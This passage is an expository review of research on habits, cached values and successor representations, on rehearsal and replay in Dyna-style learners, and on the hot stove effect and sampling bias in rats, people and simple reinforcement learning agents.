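Here V₁ is the stored value for one kind of reward and m₁ is the current need for it. If the salt lever has a stored salt value of 10 and the need is −0.5, the lever is worth 10 × −0.5 = −5. When the need rises to 1, the lever's worth immediately rises to 10, without planning or new learning. As a first check, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey and found that some responded most to signals for food and others to signals for juice.

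But this method works only when the change affects a whole kind of reward. Lithium turns a rat against one food but leaves it hungry for others. If the rat lowered its need for food in general, it would avoid every food.

### Habits with no value in them

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argue in "Habits without values" that a habit may not involve a stored value at all, so the rats may have kept pressing for some reason other than a stale value. In a separate chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that this idea fits an older view that people and animals form habits by repeating actions, whether or not a reward follows.

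In the model, every action in a given situation has a habit strength H between 0 and 1. Each time the animal takes the action, the strength changes by this rule:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

The strengths of the actions the animal did not take move toward zero at the same rate. The rule has no reward term. With α at 0.01 and no other actions in between, the strength of pressing would be 0.63 after 100 presses and 0.99 after 500, so repetition alone could produce the pattern Adams found. A goal-directed system works alongside the habits and initially gets the animal to press.

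Both accounts predict that a well-trained rat will keep pressing in the unrewarded test despite the illness. They differ on what happens when the pellets return. A stale value falls with every bad pellet, whereas a value-free habit gets stronger with every press and weakens only when the rat does something else. Turner and Balleine's rats pressed much less once pellets arrived, which is consistent with a falling value. But the bad taste might instead have prompted the goal-directed system to take over, leaving the habit unchanged.

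A better test would train rats to press two levers equally often, with one delivering far more food than the other, and then devalue the food. Rats using stale values should persist more at the lever that delivered more food, while rats with value-free habits should persist equally at both. Nelson and Killcross interpret Adams's work as evidence that exposure to the reward matters more than the number of presses, which counts against repetition alone as the explanation.

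Other results favour repetition over a stale value as the explanation. In Turner and Balleine's first experiment, pressing fell after the first part of the unrewarded test and then stayed level through the other seven, although a cached value should have kept falling. Nelson and Killcross gave some of their amphetamine-treated rats eticlopride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, during training. These rats kept pressing even when the lever delivered the food again, though a feeding test confirmed that they disliked it. A stale value is hard to reconcile with this result, but a drug-induced inability to stop might also produce it.

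*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible mechanism for habits in mice. In one part of the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions, dopamine activity followed how unexpected a movement was rather than how much reward it brought. This activity strengthened associations the mice had repeated. A modelling study of people, *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, also found that habits grew only with repetition.

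The cached-value and value-free accounts of habit differ on what it takes to break one. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) reports the argument that if habits depended on values, relearning what an outcome is worth should be enough to change them. But to change a cached value, the animal also has to repeat the action and experience the outcome. If the habit is value-free, even that would not be enough, because the animal has to practise doing something else.

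### Human tests

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) adapted the rats' test for people. Their volunteers pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training cut back on the key for that snack, but those with three days kept pressing. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) then reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people more habitual, including two with a task very similar to Tricomi's. Two later groups also failed to repeat the result. (Tasks with several steps, the subject of the next section, test people's stored values in a different way.)

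The two later groups noticed that most of their volunteers had barely changed their behaviour even after one day of training, and suggested that the task produces habits so quickly that further training adds nothing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They did not have to eat what they earned and could save it for later.

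They therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that stood for money. The analysis covered 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. They then told the students in a message that one of the two would now cost them money. Both groups pressed much less for it, and longer training did not weaken this effect. A statistical grouping classed 71 students as strong adjusters and 36 as weaker ones. Strong adjusters made up 77% of the students trained for three days and 56% of those trained for one, the opposite of the expected effect of overtraining.

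Students who rated the devalued picture less harshly also changed their behaviour less, with a correlation of 0.32. In the data from the two earlier groups, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 between how much the snack had lost its appeal and how much people cut back. These correlations support their suspicion but leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

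In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) kept the reward the same but changed how people could earn it. During training, pressing a key earned coins 60% of the time and waiting earned none. In the test, pressing still paid 60% of the time, but waiting paid 90%. They ran three experiments over three days, with 50, 57 and 147 students, and trained the students several times as much on one signal as on another. In the largest experiment, students pressed in about 91% of the available seconds during training. In the test, this fell to 40% for the heavily trained signal and 38% for the other. None of the three experiments showed a reliable effect of extra training.

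A learner with cached values would not have shown an effect of extra training either. Even the less-trained signal gave people hundreds of chances to press, enough for its values to settle, so further practice would not have changed them. In the test, pressing was as rewarding as before, so its cached value was still accurate. The cached value of waiting had become too low, but a person who never waited would not have found out. Molinero and colleagues found that people who kept pressing tended to believe that pressing still helped, so many of these presses were probably goal-directed actions based on a mistaken belief.

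Another possibility is that people do form habits but override them when they have time to think. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, trained two groups in the same way for six sessions, with 1,440 trials per person. On each trial, people saw one of four coloured buildings and chose between two responses. The correct one earned points and a picture of either faces or a landscape. In the final test, they had to respond when a tone sounded, between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds after the building appeared.

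For 28 people, the correct responses to two of the buildings had changed. With less than half a second to prepare, they got 64% of these trials right, compared with 89% for the unchanged buildings. They gave the old response about 28 percentage points less often with the most time than with the least. The other 29 learned that one kind of picture had lost its value, so they should not respond to its buildings. They held back on about 83% of these trials when rushed and did no better with more time. Correcting for people's general tendency to miss responses under time pressure showed that extra time reduced their errors slightly, but far less than in the other group.

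Some of the errors in the devaluation group may have come from forgetting. Just before the test, people correctly matched buildings to pictures 79% of the time, down from 93% in the first session, and those who remembered less tended to make more errors. Rafei and colleagues corrected the wrong matches before the test began, but the corrections may not have lasted.

We would expect rushed errors in both groups whether habits depend on cached values or on no values at all, so the difference between the groups does not favour either account. The groups' tasks also differed, because one group had to choose another response and the other had to do nothing. Du and Haith had already found that rushed people struggle more with switching to a new response than with withholding an old one. The tests with money and coins also required only withholding, which may be why they did not detect habits. But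 rats at a lever also only have to withhold a press, so this would explain the human results only if people are better at withholding than rats.

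## People who saw only the end of a path change

Making a snack unwanted can show whether a person relies on cached values, but distinguishing a successor table from a one-step model requires changing the route. Some of the researchers who had simulated such changes in mazes tested them on people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017).

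### Two paths of three pictures

In the first experiment, people watched pictures along two fixed paths, each with three pictures and a reward at the end. They could not choose where to go and only sorted each picture as a face, a scene or an object, so that the researchers could check their attention. Once they had learned the paths, they rated on a sliding scale which of the two starting pictures they preferred.

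From then on, the paths began at the middle picture. In *reward revaluation*, the two final pictures swapped rewards. In *transition revaluation*, the rewards stayed in place, but each middle picture now led to the end of the other path. Both changes made the other starting picture the better one. In control games, the rewards and transitions stayed the same. The participants then rated the starting pictures again, and their revaluation score was how far their rating had moved toward the newly better one. Of the 20 games each person played, eight were reward revaluation, eight were transition revaluation and four were controls.

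The 58 people analyzed changed their ratings much more than in the control games after both a reward change (t(57) = 10.14) and a transition change (t(57) = 9.05), but the reward change had the larger effect (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). These three average differences were 1.33, 1.19 and 0.38 times their standard deviations across people. So people adapted fairly well to new routes, though not as well as to new rewards.

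They also took longer to give the second rating after a transition change than after a reward change (t(57) = 2.08), and longer after either change than in the control games. Some may have been working out the new route when asked for the rating.

### A castle with a neglected room

A simpler explanation for these scores is that people might plan with a one-step model but learn new transitions more slowly than new rewards. In the first experiment, people needed about the same number of pictures to learn either change, but the researchers measured learning only by whether people preferred the correct middle picture. The second experiment tested this explanation more directly.

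This time people chose how to move a figure through a castle, from a starting room to one of two middle rooms and then to one of three end rooms with rewards. Of 115 people recruited online, 27 failed to learn the best choices in at least one game, which left 88. Each played one game per condition and made a single choice from the starting room at the end.

The new condition was *policy revaluation*, in which a new reward changes the best choice in a middle room. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. Suppose the left-hand middle room leads to rewards of 10 and 2, and the best reward on the right is 15. After training, a person goes right, and takes the 10 when visiting the left-hand room. Raising the 10 to 30 is reward revaluation, while raising the 2 to 30 is policy revaluation. Both changes make going left the better choice.

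Ignoring discounting, the successor table's row for going left has about 1 for the room with the 10 and about 0 for the room the person used to avoid. When the 10 rises to 30, the table gives 30 for going left, so the person switches. When the 2 rises to 30, the table still gives about 10, so the person goes right. The side door to room Z caused the same error.

A planner who is slow to learn transitions should do as well in policy revaluation as in reward revaluation, because the transitions stay the same and the planner has only a new reward to learn.

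The odds of people switching to the newly better side were about 2.2 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change, and 1.9 times as high as after a policy change. Any difference between transition and policy changes was too small to detect. Compared with the control game, where the largest reward simply grew, the odds of switching were still about 10 times as high after a transition change and 12 times as high after a policy change.

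| Learner | Reward change | Transition change | Policy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Successor table | Adapts | Fails | Fails |
| One-step model | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts |
| One-step model, slow to learn transitions | Adapts | Adapts less | Adapts |
| One-step model mixed with successor table | Adapts | Adapts less | Adapts less |
| People in the castle | Adapted | Adapted less | Adapted less |

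A planner who kept following an old decision in the left-hand room without reconsidering it would also fail policy revaluation. But people in the picture experiment had no decisions to remember, and they still had more trouble with transitions.

### Why a mixture fits

None of the pure schemes in the table matches people's behaviour, since people adjusted to every kind of change but not equally well.

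Mixing cached values with a one-step model doesn't explain why people would adjust differently to reward and transition changes either. Suppose full adjustment would move a rating by 100 points, and a person weights the one-step model at 70% and cached values at 30%. The rating moves by 70 points whether the rewards or the transitions change. If a successor table replaces the cached values, the rating moves by 100 points after a reward change and 70 after a transition change.

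Momennejad, Russek and colleagues fitted such a mixture to the average scores. The close fit in the picture experiment means little, because the mixture had two adjustable numbers and, apart from the controls, only two averages to match. The castle experiment was a stricter test because the mixture had to predict equal switching after transition and policy changes, and the data matched this prediction.

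The mixture does not specify when people do the extra work. They might plan when they face the choice, or update their stored estimates beforehand by going over old experiences in their minds.

### Tone counting and three minutes of Prokofiev

In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) tried to find out which by keeping students busy at different moments. On a black screen, the students chose between two images. Image A paid 2 cents and led to a green screen, and image B paid 1 cent and led to a blue one. The students learned to choose A almost nine times in ten. They then made 30 choices on the coloured screens alone, where green paid 1 or 2 cents and blue paid 10 or 25. Finally, they made ten choices on the black screen without feedback.

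In the first experiment, with 119 students, those who had no other task went from choosing B 12% of the time to 56%. Those who had to count high-pitched tones while learning what the coloured screens paid went only from 11% to 41%. The difference between the groups was about 0.37 standard deviations.

The students who counted also chose the better-paid image on the coloured screens less often, 70% of the time compared with 84% for those who didn't count, so perhaps they had learned less about the payoffs. A second experiment, with 172 students, makes this explanation less likely. After 30 choices on the coloured screens, the preference for B rose by 20 percentage points among students who counted and by 41 among those who didn't. After 50 choices, it rose by 44 points among those who counted and by 34 among those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant, even though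 the students who counted still learned the payoffs less well.

In the third experiment, all 106 students counted tones during the coloured screens. Some then rested for three minutes, listening to a piano piece by Prokofiev, while the others went straight to the final choices. The preference for B rose by 43 points in the group that rested and 28 in the other, although the music gave no new information about the screens.

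Counting tones during the final choices made no detectable difference in two further experiments, with 40 and 92 students. If the students had been planning at that moment, the counting should have interfered.

Gershman and colleagues think the students' minds worked like Dyna, a design Sutton published in 1990. A Dyna agent learns a one-step model and uses it between real steps to rehearse earlier actions, but it chooses actions using cached values, which the rehearsal updates. In their simulations, the agent reproduced the main results. It rehearsed once after each choice to imitate a student who was counting and twice to imitate one who wasn't.

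In the final choices, students were paid only for the first image, so a student who understood the rule and planned correctly would have stuck with A. The switch to B could mean that rehearsal had raised B's cached value, or that students thought the coloured screens still counted, as they had at the start. The experimenters told the 92 students that their earnings would not depend on second-stage choices, and choices of B still rose by about as much. The experimenters accept that some students may still have planned with a mistaken idea of the task.

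If the rest period helped by allowing rehearsal, the rehearsal probably changed cached values. A person relying on a successor table could have taken account of a new reward without the three minutes of music. Rest should help such a person mainly after a change of route, which these experiments did not include.

### Faces and scenes in the scanner

In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) looked for this rehearsal in the brain. Twenty-four people in a scanner played a thief who had to find the most money in four buildings. In each building, they learned which of two ways to go from the entrance and how much money they could get at each place beyond it. They then visited only the places beyond the entrance. In two of the buildings, the payoffs there changed enough to make the other way better.

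During this second stage, everyone had three 30-second rests. The entrance was a face if the places beyond it were scenes, and a scene if they were faces. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise brain activity for each kind of picture, and measured how strongly activity for the entrance's kind appeared during the rests. They left out the first ten seconds to exclude activity from pictures people had just seen.

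People changed their choice at the entrance when the new payoffs made it worthwhile (t(23) = 4.89) and not otherwise. In the buildings where a change was worthwhile, people whose brain activity during rest showed more signs of the kind of picture used for the entrance also changed their choices more (correlation 0.54). In the other two buildings, the correlation was −0.13. Activity for the places beyond the entrance did not reliably predict the change, so general alertness is an unlikely explanation.

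With only 24 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The correlation came mainly from buildings where the payoffs varied by chance. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the other buildings were easy enough to work out on the spot, and stress that a correlation can't show that the rehearsal caused the change. The classifier could detect only that people were thinking of a face or a scene, not that they were retracing the steps from the entrance to the money.

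The timing is at least consistent with a useful form of rehearsal. Activity for the entrance was strongest in the first rest, when the new payoffs were most surprising, and had fallen by the third. Some computer programs similarly use large prediction errors to prioritize which earlier states to update.

### A bar and an apartment

The largest test of the 2017 asymmetry so far comes from *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026). The researchers suspected that heavy drinkers rely more on a successor table, a kind of habit that devaluation tests would miss. They recruited 260 high-risk and 260 low-risk drinkers online. Half of each group searched a virtual bar for their favourite drink, and the other half searched a virtual apartment for hidden cash.

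The task had four routes through ten places. People learned the best route in 24 trips from the start, then made nine trips that began partway along, where rewards or transitions changed. Finally, they made five choices from the start without feedback. The researchers used the three kinds of revaluation from the castle and added a version of reward revaluation that put the new reward in a previously empty place.

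People again adjusted much better to reward changes than to transition changes. Across the whole sample, the odds of switching were about 25 times as high after a reward change. This figure is not directly comparable to the castle's 2.2, because the newer analysis estimates the odds for individuals and the older one estimates them for the group. Low-risk drinkers in the apartment were no more likely to switch after a transition change than in the control condition.

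But the policy result from the castle experiment did not replicate. People did about as well after a policy change as after a reward change, with odds of switching about 20 times as high as after a transition change. A planner who learns transitions slowly would produce this pattern, so the explanation that the castle experiment seemed to rule out is possible again. People had also made only three visits to each place where the routes changed.

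Musial and colleagues favor the explanation that people learned a successor table before they formed any habits. In the first four trips of each condition, everyone had to take each route once. In the castle example, a person who had visited the rooms with 10 and 2 equally often would have an entry of 0.5 for each. When the 2 rises to 30, the value of going left becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20, which is more than anything on the right. This person would pass policy revaluation but still fail when the routes change. One trip per route is too little for ordinary one-step learning to fill such a table, so people would have needed an eligibility trace, or a one-step model that they later converted into one.

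The evidence for the successor version over the slow planner is thin. When the researchers fitted both to people's choices, each combined with some cached values, the successor version scored 125.8 and the planner 130.9 on a measure where lower is better. That measure penalises extra adjustable numbers, and the planner has one more learning rate. With 125 choices, the extra rate adds about 5 points to the planner's score, which is roughly the whole gap.

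Response times don't settle the question either. People chose faster after a transition change (552 milliseconds on average) than after a reward change (599), the reverse of the 2017 result. The researchers argue that a planner would have needed more time, but someone who had not learned the new routes would have had no reason to hesitate.

The gap between how well people adjusted to reward changes and to transition changes was no larger in heavy drinkers than in light drinkers. In both groups the gap was smaller in the bar, mostly because people there adjusted less well to new rewards. The fitted models also gave cached values somewhat more weight in the bar. People had learned the best routes equally well in both settings, so those in the bar were probably not just paying less attention.

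Musial and colleagues suggest separating the two explanations by giving people more trips through the changed part of the route before the test. A slow planner would then choose better from the start, while a person using a successor table would still take the old way.

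## Options avoided after one bad result: the hot stove effect

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenter made sure the rat or volunteer encountered the new reward or route. A learner that makes its own choices may never encounter it, because it learns only about the options it tries. As in the two-door example, it keeps choosing an option it overrates and so corrects the estimate, but it stops choosing an option it underrates, so that estimate stays too low.

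Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on one again, or on a cold one either. They showed that simply repeating what has worked makes people and organizations act as if they dislike risk and change, a common behaviour usually attributed to a cautious temperament.

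### A fair gamble that everyone gives up

Suppose a learner can choose a safe option, which always gives a reward of 0, or a risky one, which gives +1 or −1 with equal chance. Both have an average reward of 0. The learner starts with the risky option, keeps a running average of its rewards, and switches permanently to the safe option once that average is below zero.

Half of all learners lose on the first trial and drop the risky option. Those that win first and then lose twice drop it on the third trial, which brings the share that have dropped it to 62.5%. This share rises to 68.75% by the fifth trial and about 92% by the 99th. Given unlimited trials, all of them drop it, because a running total that moves up or down by 1 with equal chance is certain to fall below zero.

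A learner values the option at −1 if it dropped it on the first trial, −0.33 if on the third, and −0.2 if on the fifth. The learners still choosing it after five trials value it at 0.44 on average. That estimate is too high, but they will keep collecting payoffs that pull it down. Across all learners, the average estimate after five trials is −0.42, even though every learner has correctly averaged the payoffs it received.

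Variation in the payoffs causes the avoidance, since an option that yielded exactly 0 every time would never push the average below zero. The effect therefore works against risky options. It also works against new options that go badly at first but improve with practice.

The hot stove effect can occur even when the environment and rewards stay the same. The risky option was worth 0 throughout, so a learner's estimate of −1 was wrong from the start rather than stale. In both cases, the learner gets no experience that would correct the error.

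### The gamble improves

Now suppose that from the sixth trial on, the risky option pays +1 four times in five, so it is worth 0.6 on average. The 68.75% of learners that have already dropped it never observe the change. About 1% of all learners drop it later, after another bad run. The remaining 30% keep choosing it and learn its new value, while the other 70% keep earning 0 when they could average 0.6 per trial.

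Some of the learners that gave up on the risky option now have stale values. If an estimate within 0.25 of the true value counts as accurate, an estimate of −0.2 was accurate while the option was worth 0, but it is wrong now that the option has improved. An observer could not tell these learners from those with an estimate of −1, because both groups always choose the safe option. If the risky option had got worse instead, the change would have affected only the learners still choosing it, and they would have noticed.

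Denrell and March found that learners suffer less from the effect when they adapt slowly or imprecisely, or remember less reliably. If learners in the example had to try the risky option five times before dropping it, only 50% would have dropped it by the fifth trial. But this patience leads to larger losses when the option really is bad. If the risky option wins only one time in five, a learner that quits as soon as it is one point down loses exactly 1 point in total, while the patient learner loses more than 3 on average.

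### Trying an option less often

Learners sometimes still sample options they dislike. An animal searching for one kind of plant still comes across other kinds, and a firm that prefers graduates of one university may hire a few from elsewhere when it can't find enough of them. Denrell (2020) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains in such cases.

In his main example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples. If their average is positive, the learner takes ten more, and otherwise only one more. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero.

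To see why, suppose one learner's first two payoffs average +1 and another's average −1. The first learner's payoffs total 2, and ten more samples add 0 on average, so its expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. The second learner's payoffs total −2, and it takes only one more sample, so its expected final average is −2/3. Since good and bad starts are equally common, the average across learners falls below zero.

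For a first sample of k payoffs with standard deviation σ, followed by h more if their average is above zero and l more if it is not, the expected error is

−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)].

The error is proportional to σ, so it is larger for more variable options. If the learner instead takes more samples after a bad start, h is smaller than l and the error becomes positive. The bias shrinks as samples accumulate, so it matters mostly in the short run.

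Denrell also proved the result for learners that give recent payoffs more weight, such as agents that update a cached value with a fixed learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, ten payoffs averaging 0 shrink an estimate of +1 to about 0.35, while a single payoff of 0 shrinks an estimate of −1 only to −0.9.

### Rational learners

A rational learner might avoid the problem by trusting small samples less, as a *Bayesian* learner does. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, a probability for each value the option might have, and revises those probabilities by the rules of probability theory as evidence comes in.

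Suppose half of all options are good and win 75% of the time, and the other half are bad and win 25% of the time. A win gives a reward of +1 and a loss gives −1, so good options average 0.5 per try and bad ones −0.5. The learner knows these numbers but not whether its option is good or bad. It tries the option once, stops if it loses, and tries it twice more if it wins.

| Results | Share of learners | Probability that the option is good | Estimated value |
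|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 50% | 25% | −0.25 |
| Win, then two losses | 9.4% | 25% | −0.25 |
| Win, then one win and one loss | 18.8% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Three wins | 21.9% | 96% | 0.46 |

The learners' estimates average exactly zero, the same as the average value of the options. Yet 59% of learners think their option is probably bad, when only half of the options are. The average is still zero because the pessimists have seen less, so their estimates stay moderate, while the learners with three wins are more confident.

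Denrell proved that both findings hold generally when payoffs and priors are normally distributed and better first impressions lead to larger samples. When Bayesian learners took two samples and then either ten more or one more, as before, 53.4% ended below the prior average if the payoffs had a variance of 1, and 57.7% if the variance was 5. He says these learners underestimate the option, but he is comparing their estimates with the prior average, not with the option's own average. In the example above, everyone with a good option rates it too low and everyone with a bad option rates it too high.

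### Biased averages in collected data

The same problem affects anyone who analyses data gathered by such a learner. In some clinical trials, for instance, doctors assign more patients to the treatments that look promising early on. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the average result for each treatment then tends to be too low, even for the best one.

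The proof makes two assumptions about how the collector chooses. First, a higher average so far never makes an option less likely to be sampled. Second, when the collector passes over an option, that option's earlier results don't affect which other option it picks. Many standard algorithms meet both conditions, including some that deliberately try options they know little about.

In the smallest example, a collector samples two options once each and then samples the better one again, taking the first option if they tie. If each option succeeds half the time, the expected average for each is 0.4375 rather than 0.5. An option that fails at first is often not sampled again, so its average stays at zero, while one that succeeds is usually sampled again, which lowers its average half the time.

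Nie and colleagues also simulated a greedy algorithm, which always samples the option with the highest average so far. With two options worth 1 and 0.75 and payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, the bias was −0.29 after 8 rounds and still −0.2 after 1,000. When the algorithm instead picked an option at random one time in ten, the bias almost disappeared in long runs.

An analyst can remove the bias by taking two samples each time and using only the second for the estimate, but this discards half the data. Nie and colleagues' correction left at most 18% of the bias in their short simulations, but it requires knowing the algorithm that collects the data and adding some randomness to its choices.

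That paper's title is broader than its theorem, as Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) point out in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* The theorem applies only when the analyst has fixed the option and the stopping time in advance. Suppose a collector alternates between two options and stops at the first success of option 1. If that option succeeds half the time, its expected sample average is 0.69 rather than 0.5. Picking the option with the highest average also biases the estimate upward, since luck probably raised that average.

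Shin and colleagues give a formula for the bias of a given option, where m is its average and N is how many times the collector has sampled it:

bias = −Cov(m, N) / E[N]

Cov(m, N) is the covariance, which is positive if options with higher averages get more samples, and E[N] is the expected number of samples. In the fair gamble after five trials, the covariance is about 1.15 and E[N] is 2.75, which gives the −0.42 found earlier. The learners still gambling at that point overestimated the option, so both kinds of bias can occur in the same group.

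### Good beans left uneaten

Researchers have also studied how people fail to correct a bad impression of something because they avoid it. The review chapter *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) covers studies in which this could explain risk aversion and mistrust of others. For example, someone who trusts too few people has few chances to learn that more people deserve trust.

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004), 88 students played a computer game in which they survived by eating beans. The 36 beans differed in shape and number of speckles, and each appeared three times. Eating a bean added or removed 10 units of energy, and students saw its effect only if they ate it. Afterwards, they correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. As the game went on, they ate fewer of the bad beans but no more of the good ones.

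Each type of bean always had the same effect, so a good bean never gave a bad result by chance. But no simple rule separated good beans from bad ones, and students who mistook a good type for a bad one stopped eating it and never discovered their mistake.

Another possible explanation is that people pay more attention to losses. In a second experiment, with 208 students, half were also told what the beans they refused would have done. These students learned good and bad beans equally well, while the others again learned the bad ones better. Extra attention to losses should have affected both groups. It may still explain why both groups tended to judge beans they had never seen as bad.

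The researchers then tried to change how many beans people accepted. For some students, they framed the game in terms of gains and added mazes in which animals looked for food. For the others, they framed it in terms of avoiding losses, and the animals in the mazes were escaping from predators. The gain group accepted 69% of the beans and showed a smaller gap between good and bad beans than the loss group, which accepted 56%. Differences in how often students accepted beans statistically accounted for the smaller gap. The gap also shrank, without disappearing, when good beans earned 10 points and bad ones took away only 2.

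### Bees with two legs

In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) report that the original form of the effect, in which a person gives up on one option after bad luck, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. They studied a version that depends on attention instead of luck.

In one experiment, 101 people recruited online collected honey from 16 kinds of cartoon bees. The bees differed in four features, and a combination of two features, such as two legs and single wings, marked the dangerous ones. Honey earned 2 cents and a sting cost 10. After being stung, a person might decide that all two-legged bees were dangerous, avoid them, and never learn that the ones with double wings were harmless.

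In a final test, people who had seen results only for the bees they approached chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for people who had also seen results for the bees they avoided. The first group's choices fitted a rule based on a single feature more closely, so they weren't just guessing more. They also thought that 36% of the hives were dangerous, compared with 28% in the other group and a true figure of 25%, though the difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

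In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) later found that people kept falling into this trap despite several changes to the task that should have helped them avoid it.

The trap also keeps people from noticing changes. In *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2023) gave a similar task to 214 people and changed the dangerous combination partway through without telling them. For instance, two-legged bees with single wings might become safe, while those with double wings became dangerous. Twenty-one people had been using a one-feature rule that made them avoid all the affected bees. None of them noticed the change, and 19 kept using the rule to the end. Among people who had learned the correct rule from the same limited feedback, 69% noticed. In a second experiment, preparing people to expect a change did not help.

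The change did not lower the trapped people's earnings, because avoiding all two-legged bees earned 8 of the 12 available points in each block of trials both before and after it. They had been right about the single-winged bees and wrong about the double-winged ones, and the change reversed this. Watching for a fall in earnings would therefore not have alerted them to the change.

### Small samples

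A person may also reject a good option because they have seen, or remember, only a few of its results. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) used problems in which relying on few results and the hot stove effect sometimes lead to opposite choices. In each of three problems, 42 students in Kyoto chose between two unmarked buttons 400 times and saw only the payoff of the button they pressed.

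In the first problem, one button paid 4 points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.2, while the other always paid 3. Someone who judges the risky button by five of its payoffs will usually favour it, because about 74% of the time at least four of the five will be 4s. The hot stove effect makes people less likely to choose the risky button, since they can abandon it for good after a run of zeros. In an earlier experiment by Greg Barron and Ido Erev, people chose the risky button 63% of the time, which suggested that reliance on small samples was the stronger influence. Fujikawa's students chose it 48% of the time, and he concluded that the two influences were about equally strong.

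In another problem, the risky button paid 32 points 10% of the time, so it was again worth 3.2 on average, against a certain 3 from the safe button. Five payoffs from the risky button will include no win 59% of the time, so both influences favour the safe button. The students chose the risky button only 22% of the time, compared with 28% in the earlier experiment.

Comparing two groups of students in different countries is a weak way to measure either influence, and the individual results from the first problem are more informative. Three students each pressed the better button only once in 400 choices, which would fit the hot stove effect if that one try paid nothing. Two others never pressed it, so a bad payoff can't have put them off, but they were just as unable to find out that it was better.

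### Seeing what the other option would have paid

Fujikawa points out that the clearest evidence for reliance on small samples comes from experiments that also show people the payoffs from the option they didn't choose, or that allow or require them to sample both options. These designs largely remove the hot stove effect.

After five trials of the fair gamble, a learner that sees what the risky option would have paid on every trial has an unbiased average. Half of these learners value the option below zero, compared with the 69% that dropped it in the earlier case. When the option improves to 0.6, they all detect the improvement. Even a learner that saw five losses in a row needs only about eight more trials, on average, to bring its running total back to zero.

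Learners don't need feedback on every trial to avoid the trap. Rich and Gureckis simulated learners in the bee task. Some saw only the results of their own choices, while others got feedback on randomly chosen trials, but no more often. The learners with random feedback did not fall into the trap, so the trapped learners had enough feedback overall but too little about the options they avoided.

Better information does not guarantee better choices. In the final test with the bees, people who had seen all the results did not earn significantly more, partly because a few of them approached nearly every bee and were stung often. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, only a little over 60% of those who saw all the results eventually learned the new rule after the change.

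A learner often doesn't see the payoffs of the options it turns down, so it has to risk trying them again to find out. Some artificial agents receive a bonus for doing this, as the next section describes, but young children seem to do it without one. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, preschoolers and children in their first years of school tried more options than adults in a task with a similar trap, and they learned better which options were good.

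## A simulated maze in which a shortcut opens

Even a learner that plans can keep avoiding an option that has improved. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) describes simulated agents in two small mazes that changed partway through. In one maze, the agents' known path closed, and in the other, a better path opened where they no longer went. Dyna-Q, a version of the Dyna design from the tone-counting experiments, recovered from the closure but never found the better path.

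### How Dyna-Q works

Dyna-Q stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. On every step it does four things:

1. It takes the action with the highest value. (Many versions occasionally take a random action instead.)
2. It updates the value of that action.
3. It records the reward and the next state in its model, replacing any earlier record for the same action in the same state.
4. It picks a remembered state and action at random, looks up the result in the model, and updates the value as if it had just taken that action again. It repeats this a fixed number of times, ten in Sutton's experiments, before it moves again.

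It uses the same rule for real and remembered steps:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

This is the TD rule from the two-door example, using the value of the best action in the next state as that state's value.

The extra updates carry the effect of a reward back more than one step per trip, which makes learning much faster. Sutton found that a related agent with 100 extra updates per step usually took the shortest path by its fourth trip.

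The model keeps only the latest result for each action, so a single new experience corrects an entry. A replay buffer would still hold all the old records.

### The known path closes

The maze is a grid of six rows and nine columns, with a wall across it. The agent starts below the wall and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal above it, then returns to the start. The wall initially has a gap at its right end, near the goal. After 1,000 steps, Sutton closed this gap and opened another that made the trip longer. Over 50 runs, Dyna-Q reliably found the new path after about 800 steps.

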